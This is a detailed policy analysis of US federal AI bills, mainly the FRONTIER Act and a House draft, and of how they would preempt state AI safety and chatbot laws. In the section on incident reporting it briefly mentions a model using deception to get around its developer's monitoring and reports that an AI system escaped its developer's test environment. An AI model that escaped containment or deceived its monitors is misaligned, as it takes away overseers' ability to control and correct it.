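The preemption clause covers any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deploying it, including choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning, and deciding whether the model is safe or capable enough to release. States therefore could not require developers to test models before releasing them, Insurance Journal reported.

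The draft exempts generally applicable laws and common-law remedies from preemption, so victims of a disaster could still sue for negligence. It also exempts laws on anything that happens when a model is deployed or afterward, including the offering or use of products that contain AI.

In its own list of affected laws, Trahan's office wrote that the draft would "federalize" SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which implies that their rules would move into federal law rather than be lost. But the bill makes no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The federal version would be stronger on audits and weaker on deadlines.

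The office also lists two California laws that the draft would preempt without an equivalent replacement. AB 2013 requires developers of any size to post summaries of their training data, which the federal transparency report would not include. The office's reason is that AB 2013 burdens startups and open-source developers as well as large companies. The draft would also preempt the part of SB 942 that requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. A federal agency would develop voluntary standards instead.

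These two losses are a problem if the draft is meant to be a matched trade. Training data and watermarks have little to do with catastrophic risk, and Congress would replace each duty with something optional or with nothing.

### The dispute over "specifically regulating"

The list from Trahan's office is short, but Bullock thinks courts would make it much longer. No existing preemption statute contains the phrase "specifically regulating", so no court has interpreted it. The phrase is narrower than "related to", the wording that greatly weakened state consumer law in the airline cases. But Bullock thinks it is broader than "expressly regulates", the wording in the federal spam law, which preempts a state law only if its text names the forbidden subject. He expects courts to consider what a state law does in practice.

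His main precedent is the pork case, *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court held that California's sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". The Court reasoned that a state could otherwise impose any rule on slaughterhouses by rewriting it as a ban on selling the meat.

An AI equivalent of the law in *Harris* would be a state law that banned companies from selling any model that had not passed a bioweapons test. It would be written as a rule about distribution, which the draft leaves to the states, but in practice it would require a test before release, which the draft counts as development. A court following *Harris* would probably strike it down.

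Bullock applies this test to laws that nobody would call frontier safety laws. He thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt:

- California's AB 2013;
- Colorado's SB 189;
- TRAIGA, a Texas law that, among other things, prohibits developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes;
- some of California's privacy regulations on automated decisions.

He thinks it might also preempt child-safety laws on chatbots, if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they train their models.

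The newsletter Out of Control published a reply, *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*. Bullock repeatedly writes that the draft would preempt laws on "AI development", but the clause covers the development of AI *models*. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, while companies and hobbyists build hundreds of thousands of AI systems every year. The newsletter's writer would not count building a system on top of a model as model development.

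The two sides of the dispute partly use the same words for different things. State laws often divide companies into developers, who build AI software, and deployers, who use it. The draft instead separates making a model from everything that happens once the model is available. A company that builds a hiring tool with somebody else's model is therefore a developer in Colorado, but under the draft its work comes after deployment, where states keep their authority. Bullock may be right that courts would look at practical effects, but on this reading that would hardly matter, because very few state laws regulate how companies train models, even in practice.

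The newsletter's writer concedes that the draft would arguably preempt AB 2013's training data rules and some of California's privacy regulations, but thinks most of TRAIGA and SB 189 would survive. TRAIGA regulates AI systems and bars the Texas attorney general from seeking civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed.

| State law | Trahan's office | Bullock | *A Missing Word* |
|---|---|---|---|
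| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | "Federalized" | Preempted | Preempted |
| AB 2013 (training data) | Preempted | Almost certainly preempted | Arguably preempted in part |
| SB 942 (watermarks) | Preempted in part | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | Not listed | Some almost certainly preempted | Some arguably preempted |
| TRAIGA (Texas) | Not listed | Almost certainly preempted | Survives |
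| SB 189 (Colorado) | Not listed | Almost certainly preempted | Mostly survives |
| Child-safety chatbot laws | Not listed | Possibly preempted | Survive |

The newsletter is right that the word matters, and Bullock's article would be stronger if it had addressed this. But the clause covers *any* AI model, and the draft defines a model as a set of weights that a machine-learning process calculated from training data. That definition covers much more than the expensive models the newsletter refers to. If the software company in the Denver hiring example trained its own small model to rank résumés, it would be a model developer under the draft.

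Even then, most of SB 189 would probably survive. The rejected applicant would still get notice and a chance at human review, because those duties fall on the employer using the software. The part at risk is the software company's duty to document its training data. A court would have to decide whether requiring a company to describe its training amounts to regulating the training. Trahan's office evidently thinks it does, since it put AB 2013 on its list.

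TRAIGA is a harder case because a developer's purpose in building a system can make it illegal, even if Texas waits for a release before seeking penalties. If a company fine-tuned an image model to produce illegal deepfakes, choosing that objective would count as development under the draft's definition. Texas could still prosecute under general laws against child sexual abuse material, which Trahan's office expects to survive.

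The watermark rule is also hard to reconcile with the newsletter's reading. A company can add a watermark after a model has produced an image, without changing the model's weights. If the draft preempts any of SB 942, as one sponsor's office believes, the clause covers more than making models.

### One chatbot law under both readings

Both sides discuss Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act. It requires operators, meaning anyone who makes a conversational AI service available to the public, to make certain disclosures, maintain protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts, take measures to protect minors, and provide account and privacy tools.

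Suppose a company in Boise runs a companion chatbot on a model that it rents from a large developer, and a 15-year-old user writes that he wants to kill himself. On the newsletter's reading, the company can comply with Idaho's act without changing the model. It can run a separate program that detects such messages and refers the boy to a crisis line, and it can filter the chatbot's replies. The company did not train the model, and Idaho is regulating a service that the company offers to the public, so the draft would leave the law alone. Idaho's act also protects the model's developer from liability when another company's chatbot violates the act.

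A different company might train its own model and sell the chatbot itself. It could tell a court that filters miss too many dangerous conversations and the only reliable way to protect minors is to train the model to respond differently. On Bullock's reading, Idaho's rule might then work like the ban on selling pork. Its text would cover only the service, but the company could comply only by changing how it trains the model, so the draft would preempt the rule.

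The newsletter has the better argument about Idaho's law. Disclosures and account tools are ordinary software features, and even the suicide protocol does not obviously require new training. The exemption for laws on offering AI services also fits Idaho's law well. Even Bullock says only that such laws might be at risk. Companies could still sue, and a three-year restriction might expire before the courts settled what it meant.

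A stricter chatbot law could be preempted on either reading. A state that required developers to train their models not to flatter children, or to test them for flattery before release, would be explicitly regulating model development. The sponsors could protect more of these laws by limiting preemption to state rules on catastrophic risk. Bullock expects such a limit to win over opponents, including child-safety advocates.

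### Reactions to the draft

Technology companies praised the draft, while most early opponents thought it took too much power from the states. On the day the draft was released, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a group of House Democrats, said in its statement *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) that the proposal "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not be the basis for productive dialogue.

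Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into a ceiling, according to Roll Call. His group had already begun running ads in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts, urging her to oppose a ban on state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" and that states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

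Steinhauser's principle is sound, but his examples depend on how courts would read the clause. Nearly all the state laws he had in mind would survive on the newsletter's reading. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the release, read it the same way. She praised the draft in the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) for setting a national standard on model development while "preserving the ability of states and parents to protect children". Carson's complaint about a ceiling is harder to answer, at least for frontier safety, because the draft would stop New York from requiring a 72-hour report.

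The draft would give supporters of broad preemption little of what they wanted. States could still regulate employers, lenders and anyone else who uses AI, and could require the bias audits that Thierer had asked Congress to stop.

Industry mostly criticized the federal duties. NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supported the effort but objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" that might expose trade secrets. The White House was another obstacle because, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), it had been skeptical of any approach with strict requirements for companies. Weaker audits might have pleased both, but would have lost the support of Democrats and safety groups.

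Bullock joked that the draft was a true bipartisan compromise because "everyone hates it". He thought the House Democrats' criticism was misguided, because no other bill came close to its frontier rules. He still thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, partly for political reasons, since Congress would override child-safety rules with powerful supporters in exchange for a bill that did nothing for child safety. He also worried that Congress might pass this framework, consider the subject closed and leave it in place as models became more dangerous.

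The first objection depends on his broad reading of the clause, so it would mostly disappear if the newsletter is right. The second applies under either reading, although the three-year limit makes it less serious.

Bullock wanted the sponsors to fix the draft, and he thought rejecting it outright had drawbacks too. On June 12, eight days after the draft's release, the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public altogether. The administration had no procedure designed for such a decision, and Anthropic got no hearing. The draft would not have given CAISI clear power to block a model either, but it would have put independent auditors inside the company before the dispute began.

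## The FRONTIER Act and the congressional proposals after it

On July 23, 2026, seven weeks after they released the Great American AI Act draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its frontier safety rules as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is 74 pages long, down from the draft's 269. The sponsors dropped the scholarships, labor statistics and other unrelated titles, gave the Commerce Department power to suspend a dangerous model, and narrowed preemption to three subjects. They also removed the three-year limit, so the federal duties and the restriction on states would be permanent.

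### Three tiers of developer

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained, or began training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register with Commerce |
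| Very large frontier developer | Also had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

Companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. The top tier contains roughly five companies, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (Parshall, 2026), a close study of the bill by the founder of the Canary Institute for AI Policy.

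The June draft exempted any developer with less than $50 million in revenue, however powerful its models. The July bill closes most of that gap. A company that has spent $2 billion on frontier research and sold nothing would now have to report a stolen model or a loss of control. It still would not need a framework, because a company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to fall in the large tier. If it never released a model, it would also never have to publish a transparency report. Ball's 2025 bill, whose threshold depended only on spending, would have required a framework from the same company.

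The middle tier also covers different companies than the state laws do. A startup that earns $100 million a year and has spent $1.5 billion would count as large under the federal bill but not in California, where the threshold is $500 million in yearly revenue. A bank with $40 billion in revenue that trained one frontier model for $300 million would count as large in California but would have only the basic federal duties.

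The Commerce Department could raise all these thresholds but never lower them. The bill directs the department to consider better algorithms when it sets them, but better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computation, which is usually a reason to lower a computing threshold. Parshall has asked the sponsors to let the department lower the computing threshold.

The list of incidents that developers must report is longer than in the June draft. It includes unauthorized access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's monitoring, which the draft had left out. Of these, only harm from a catastrophic risk involves injury or damage. Parshall thinks "loss of control" covers any model that breaks out of its test environment, though the bill does not define the phrase.

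In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Houchin pointed out that a leading AI system had escaped its developer's test environment that week. The incident involved OpenAI, the developer, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Parshall notes that Hugging Face, the victim, published its account five days before OpenAI did. Under the bill, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the incident once it had good reason to believe it had lost control.

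The definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than in June in one respect, because the deaths or damage must again come from a single incident, as in California. Unlike California's definition, it also covers help in making a cyber weapon.

### Audits and continuing assessment

Large developers would undergo an annual compliance audit that closely follows Illinois's, including the same 30-day deadline for publishing a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Commerce would also have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, whereas the June draft had only allowed it to set them.

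An IVO would judge whether the largest developers' precautions were good enough, using the June draft's test of whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO would report at least every six months, and sooner if new information undermined an earlier finding. Commerce could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

Suppose an IVO finds that a model's filters fail to block questions about making a virus more contagious, and recommends that the developer withdraw the model until it fixes them. The IVO would send its report to the developer and to Commerce at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do, and the IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was adequate. Within 30 days of getting the original report, the developer would have to send that opinion to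 Commerce and publish a redacted version of the report. The June draft would have kept the reports from the public.

But if the developer replied that it would fix the filters next quarter, and the IVO called this inadequate, the developer might not have broken any rule. The bill does not directly require developers to carry out recommendations, and the fines of up to $1 million a day apply to procedural failures, such as not responding or withholding records. Commerce's rules on corrective action might fill the gap, but their wording comes from the June draft, so Bullock's doubts about it still apply.

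Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) raised a related objection in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. He pointed out that the bill leaves developers to decide whether to release a risky model, even though they have a strong incentive to do so. This is true of the initial decision, because developers would not need an IVO's approval to release a model. After a release, a critical public report would pressure the company, and Commerce could suspend the model if the danger were great enough.

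The bill does little to establish the office that would implement it. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the job of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The commerce secretary would appoint this official without Senate confirmation. The bill provides no money for the office, whereas the June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI. Developers' registration fees would cover only the cost of registration.

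Parshall also objects that the bill gives the office no power to investigate, issue subpoenas or demand documents. He contrasts this with aviation, where one body collects confidential reports and another, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. He is mostly right about the lower tiers, where the office would depend on what developers submitted. His objection is too strong for the largest developers, since the Under Secretary could ask for any IVO's unredacted assessment and the material behind it.

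### Emergency orders

The June draft did not clearly give anyone the power to stop a model. Under Section 8 of the July bill, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power over internal use matters because a company's most capable model is often unreleased.

The secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger left no time. Take an order served on March 1:

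- The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing. If it asked on March 3, the secretary would have to hold the hearing and decide by April 2, and would bear the burden of showing adequate evidence.
- The provisional order would lapse seven days after that decision, so by April 9 at the latest. Without a hearing it would lapse on April 15, after 45 days.
- While the provisional order was in force, the secretary could replace it with a final order, backed by written findings. A final order issued on April 9 would run for 90 days, until July 8.
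- The secretary could renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, without limit, but would have to make a new finding on current facts each time.

No court could review the provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. In this example, the model could be off for more than five weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. If the secretary let a provisional order lapse, a judge might never decide whether it had been justified, but the secretary could not issue another on the same facts.

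The federal district court in Washington, D.C., would hear challenges to final orders, with appeal to the D.C. Circuit. A challenge would not automatically pause the order, and the court could set the order aside only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, a judge asks whether the decision was reasonable instead of deciding the matter anew. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could face up to ten years in prison.

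An order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer could not resume under a new name. It would have much less effect on a model whose weights were already public. It binds only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, so others could keep running their copies.

The word "imminent" may be less restrictive than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is already a foreseeable chance of disaster. A secretary could argue that a risk is present as soon as the chance exists, even if the disaster is years away. Because provisional orders are not subject to court review, a cooperative secretary and an aggressive one could use the power very differently.

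No federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk outside the hearing process. The administration could not have used that ground to withdraw Anthropic's Fable 5 through export controls, as it did in June, without a hearing. It might still have argued that it was controlling foreign access.

The emergency power would depend on Commerce learning of a risk in time. An IVO that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, but only the top tier would have IVOs. Parshall notes that for everyone else, the Under Secretary would receive incident reports but have no duty to pass them on, and that the secretary would never have a duty to act.

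### The three subjects in Section 9

Section 9 would stop states from putting "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subjects:

- disclosure about catastrophic risk, including frameworks, test results, and a model's capabilities or training where the disclosure relates to that risk;
- outside auditing, verification or certification of how a developer handles catastrophic risk;
- reporting safety and security incidents to a government.

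It preserves generally applicable laws, rules on deployers and users, laws protecting minors, and rules on how state governments buy and use AI.

This is much closer to matched preemption than the June draft, which covered all model development. Trahan's office had expected the June draft to preempt, at least in part, California's laws on training data and watermarks. Both would survive here because they do not concern catastrophic risk. Colorado's SB 189 would survive too, including the software company's duty to document its training data, so the rejected applicant in Denver would lose no protections.

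The July bill would also preserve state chatbot laws. The June draft would probably have preempted a state rule requiring developers to train models not to flatter children. The July bill would let that rule stand because its exemption for laws protecting minors has no condition about model development. Laws protecting adults, such as Idaho's suicide protocols, don't need the exemption because they fall outside the three subjects.

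SB 53's protection for whistleblowers would probably survive the bill, because Section 9 covers disclosure and reporting "by a developer", which does not describe an employee who reports a danger. That would be useful, since the sponsors dropped the whistleblower title that was in their June draft and did not replace it. ARI's objection that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation is slightly overstated, because the bill would let any member of the public report a safety incident to Commerce in confidence. But the bill would not protect an employee outside California who did so from being fired.

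States could also still ban the release of any model that the developer's own tests showed could help someone make a bioweapon, a power the sponsors may not have intended to leave them. Section 9 would not bar such a law, because it would not require disclosure, an outside audit or an incident report. The state would have trouble enforcing the ban, because it could not routinely demand the test results. Developers would argue that the federal system leaves no room for such a law. They could point to the exemption for rules on deployers, which applies only if the rules put no duties on developers about model development or release. But that condition limits one exemption and does not itself preempt anything.

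Section 9 is badly drafted on incident reporting. The bill's own reporting duty covers only frontier models, but its bar on states covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", lists the "material failure of a safety mitigation" as an example, and applies to anyone who trains or builds an AI model of any size. A state might, for instance, require the developer of a small model that suggests drug doses to tell the health department whenever a safeguard fails. Read literally, Section 9 would block that rule, and no federal rule would replace it. The heading "Frontier AI Incident Reporting" would help the state defend its rule in court. ARI warned that the clause might reach laws protecting patients and consumers, and this is the most likely place for that to happen. The state could avoid the problem by requiring hospitals to report instead.

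### Whether "new" spares the existing laws

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes Section 9 as "aimed at" laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The text is less clear, because it bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations without defining "new" or giving a date to measure it from. Ball's 2025 bill used the same wording and had the same problem.

California could argue that its obligations are not new, because developers have had to meet them since January 2026. The argument has some force, because the word "new" would be unnecessary if every AI-specific duty counted as new.

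Developers have a better argument from the word "enforce". If the bar covered only laws passed after the federal act, states could not adopt those laws and would have almost nothing to enforce. The word makes most sense if Section 9 also covers existing laws. "New" can then mean a duty that goes beyond what a developer already owed under general law, such as the duty not to defraud customers. That reading overlaps with the exemption for generally applicable laws, but the exemptions are written as a rule of construction, which is meant to clarify the main clause. The bill's purpose also supports this reading. Obernolte's office said the bill would create a "uniform national standard", and freezing three states' laws in place while barring the other 47 from passing their own would not do that.

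So the word "new" probably does not exempt the frontier duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 from preemption. The exemption for generally applicable laws would not protect them either, since the Institute for Law & AI thinks a court would probably find that SB 53 singles out AI companies. But the states would have enough of a case to sue, and the sponsors could have prevented the dispute by adding "whether enacted before or after this Act".

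Even if the states won, some of their laws would still be limited. Illinois's audits do not begin until January 2028, so a court would treat them as new if it dated an obligation from the day companies must first meet it. Section 9 also covers regulations, so New York's office in the Department of Financial Services could keep enforcing the RAISE Act but could not add regulations under it.

### A bar with no end date and no delay

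The bar on states does not expire, whereas the June draft's would have ended after three years and Bullock had suggested two. Developers content with the federal rules would therefore never need to bargain again, and states would regain their authority only if Congress voted to return it.

The bar would also start too early. If the bill had become law on January 1, 2027, the bar would have applied that day. The federal incident-reporting system could have taken until June 30, and frameworks and compliance audits until January 1, 2028. The largest developers would have had a year to hire an IVO after Commerce licensed the first one with room for a client. If that licensing took until 2028, the first assessments might not have begun until 2029. During 2027, neither California nor the federal government could have required anyone to publish a framework. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research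 Institute, which otherwise praised the bill in Trahan's collection of reactions, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

Parshall found that states could also lose protection because the bill doesn't say what happens if a court strikes down part of it. A trade group might persuade a court that the transparency duties violate developers' freedom of speech, and Parshall fears that preemption would then remain permanently without those duties. The court would first ask whether Congress would have wanted preemption without the duties, and the states could argue that it plainly would not have. Congress could still remove the risk by adding one sentence to the bill.

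Despite these faults, people who had been wary of the June draft liked the bill. Bullock, who had thought the draft would do more harm than good, called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Leicht said it was "actually worth going for". Trahan's office collected both comments, so the selection favors the bill, but Bullock had been one of the draft's most detailed critics. The consumer group Public Knowledge also supported the bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, published by Trahan's office. Narrower preemption seems to have had the effect Bullock predicted.

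### Trahan's November revisions and the SAFE AI Act outline

On November 19, 2026, sixteen days after the midterm elections, Trahan revised the bill to turn its federal ceiling into a floor, so that states could keep or pass stronger frontier safety laws. The revised bill would also let officials order a developer to correct a problem and require Senate confirmation for the head of the new office.

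A federal floor would remove most of the problems with Section 9. The meaning of "new" would matter much less, since SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 could all stay in force where they were at least as strong as the federal law. There would be no year-long gap in 2027, and if a court struck down the federal duties, the state ones would remain. A future New York legislature could also require a stolen model to be reported within 24 hours instead of 72.

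The power to order corrections would fill the gap in the IVO system. In the earlier example, where the developer promised to fix its virus filters next quarter, Commerce could order it to fix them now. Under the July text, the department could only have done nothing or declared an imminent catastrophic risk. Most problems that auditors find are likely to be too serious to ignore but not serious enough to justify that declaration.

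A floor would weaken the bill's political appeal. Obernolte and several co-sponsors had presented the July bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules, and Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised it for offering uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". With a floor, the bill would no longer be a trade, because Congress would give developers nothing in return for the federal duties.

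Developers might lose less than this suggests. The July bill's audits and 72-hour deadline might meet Illinois's and California's conditions for accepting federal rules in place of their own, so a company could satisfy much of existing state law by following the federal rules. It would still lose protection from future state laws.

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, have outlined a SAFE AI Act that would also preserve stronger state protections. A federal floor therefore has at least one Republican supporter in the House. The proposal has no statutory text, so it leaves open the important question about any floor, which is who decides whether a state rule is stronger. For example, a state might require developers to publish their bioweapons tests in full, while the federal rule let them redact dangerous details. The state's rule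 would give the public more information, but it might also help an attacker. A bill that preserved "stronger" laws without defining the word would leave judges to settle such cases.

### The Senate talks

Senators were discussing more demanding rules, but it was less clear what would happen to state laws. By September 2026 three of them were negotiating a bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the chair of the Commerce Committee and main sponsor of the failed Senate moratorium; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They had not published any text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relies on Reuters for its account of the talks, and Reuters' sources were two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with them.

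The central idea was a duty of care, which would require companies with the most advanced models to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. The proposal would go further than the House bill, which requires developers to describe their precautions and has auditors judge them. A developer that fully followed its published framework could still violate a duty of care if the framework was careless.

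The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The House's emergency orders depend on an imminent risk and lapse unless the secretary renews them. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have, so it is too early to call their version stronger than the House's. They also disagreed about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test models.

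Stan reports that the draft would override state AI laws but does not specify which ones. If the senators preempted only state rules on catastrophic risk, they would be offering a frontier-law trade with stronger federal duties than the House bill has. If they preempted state AI laws generally, as Cruz tried to do in 2025, they would also remove SB 189 and the chatbot laws. The Denver applicant would then lose her notice in exchange for better protection against bioweapons.

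A federal duty of care could also affect lawsuits. Suppose a developer persuaded Commerce that its precautions were reasonable, and its model then helped someone poison a city's water. The developer might argue that the federal duty had replaced state negligence law, and the victims' case could fail. A clause preserving common-law claims would prevent that, so it would be one of the first things to look for in any Senate text.

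The talks did not go smoothly. Before the August recess, Cruz had canceled a markup, the session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. In September he said the committee might hold one after all. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, then raised concerns in public (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Gold still considered the bill the most likely vehicle for federal action that year.

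### Cantwell's framework and Cato's objection

By early October, Cantwell had a frontier AI framework of her own. Londono (2026) objected to it for the Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*. He accepts that a federal framework could benefit both consumers and industry, but only if it is "a unifying, preemptive statute". He argues that experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork of state rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating.

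The objection is strongest against a federal law that adds a fourth set of duties to the three that states already have, each with its own forms and definitions. A developer would then pay for a new federal system and get no relief from the old ones. But the three state frontier laws barely conflict, so Londono's point would apply more to chatbot laws than to frontier AI, the subject of Cantwell's framework. A single preemptive federal law can also be weak, as Andreessen Horowitz's proposed label would be, and someone worried about catastrophic risk would want to know how strict the law was before agreeing that it should replace the others.

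### Congress in December 2026

The House referred H.R. 9925 to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. At the start of December, Congress had not enacted a frontier safety law. Bills that have not become law expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act.

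Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, which matters a good deal for preemption because committee chairs decide which bills get a hearing and which text the committee starts from. Cruz will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Cantwell, as its senior Democrat, is in line to take it. Thune will no longer control the Senate's schedule. In the House, Trahan will be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority, so a reintroduced bill is more likely to start from her November floor than from the July ceiling.

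Starting negotiations from a federal floor is easier than passing one. A Senate bill will still need 60 votes, so Democrats will need Republicans, and President Trump can veto it. Preemption is the obvious thing for Republicans to ask for in return. Democrats have less reason than before to grant it early, because failing to reach a deal would now hurt them less. The RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's audits follow a year later. Each date makes it harder for Congress to offer a weak federal rule in exchange for the states' authority, but also gives developers more reason to accept a strong one, provided that it really replaces the state laws.

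The most readily available compromise is probably the July bill's three-subject list with some of the November changes added. For example, Congress could let each federal duty replace the corresponding state laws only when it took effect, and could keep the power to order corrections. Developers would have a single set of rules by about 2029, and no state would have to give up its framework rule, audits or reporting deadline before a federal equivalent existed.

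## The White House proposals for preempting state AI laws

The sponsors of the House bills offered frontier safety rules in return for preemption. The White House has asked for broader preemption than they did, and none of its published proposals includes frontier safety duties for developers. It first tried an executive order in December 2025 and offered the states nothing in return. In 2026 it turned to Congress and began to offer laws protecting children and creators.

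### The December 2025 order

President Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025, days after House leaders gave up on adding preemption to the defense bill. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argues that fifty sets of rules are hard on startups and that some states make companies build "ideological bias" into their models. It names only one state law, Colorado's 2024 act, and objects that the act's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to "produce false results" to avoid treating protected groups differently.

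The software in the Denver hiring example might rank women lower because it learned from an employer's past choices. The administration's theory is that this ranking is the model's truthful output, so a state that makes the developer even out the results is requiring a falsehood. But a ranking is a prediction about who will do the job well. If the past choices were biased, the prediction may be wrong, and correcting it would make it more accurate. The theory is stronger when the scores are accurate but the law still counts the difference between groups against the company.

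A president cannot repeal state laws, so Trump used federal agencies to put pressure on the states:

- The attorney general would set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days, and states on the list would lose some of their federal broadband money.
- Other agencies would consider withholding discretionary grants from states that enforced such laws.
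- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that overrode conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs".

The FCC's task posed the greatest threat to state frontier safety laws, which mostly require reporting and disclosure. A weak FCC standard could in principle have displaced SB 53's reporting requirements without a vote in Congress. But Trump cited no statute giving the commission this power over AI models, and courts would have required one.

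The order also required Trump's advisers to write a preemption proposal for Congress that exempted state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions applied only to the proposal, so they did not bar the task force from suing over a child-safety law. They also did not cover hiring laws or frontier safety laws.

According to Jung, only the Justice Department met the March 11 deadline, by creating the task force on January 9. In late June the Commerce Department had still not published its list. The FCC could not start because its deadline ran from the publication of that list.

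### The March 2026 framework

The White House published its proposal for Congress on March 20, 2026. In the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a document of a few pages, it asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". In particular, states should not be able to:

- regulate AI development;
- unduly burden people's use of AI for anything that would be lawful without AI;
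- penalize developers when somebody else breaks the law with their models.

The first item covers frontier safety laws. Kraus (2026), in the Lawfare article *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, expects it to threaten SB 53's duty to publish and follow a safety framework more than the law's duty to report incidents, which also applies to models already in use.

The second covers consumer AI laws. An employer in Denver can rank applicants by hand without telling them how, so SB 189's notice requirement burdens the use of software for a lawful activity. Judges would have to decide whether the burden was undue. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* points out that courts are familiar with undue burdens from interstate commerce cases, where they weigh a law's burden against its local benefits. The framework doesn't mention benefits, so a court might give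 no weight to how the notice helps applicants.

Just Security also objects that some lawful activities become more harmful when software does them. A shop can legally set its own prices, but if competitors feed their private data into one pricing program, the program can coordinate their prices faster than antitrust law was designed to handle.

Kraus reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said the principle would also cover state laws "banning particular verticals", meaning whole lines of business. He was reacting to a New York bill on chatbots that give professional advice, such as legal advice. The principle fits such bans badly. Nevada and Illinois, for example, have banned chatbots from practicing therapy, but they had already banned unlicensed people from doing so.

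The third item concerns developers' liability for crimes that other people commit with their models. If a criminal used a model to poison a city's water, the victims might sue the developer for negligence. The White House would let states keep enforcing laws of "general applicability", which should include negligence law. The developer could still argue that damages would penalize it for someone else's crime. Just Security interprets the item as overriding the old rule that manufacturers are liable for defects that make misuse more likely.

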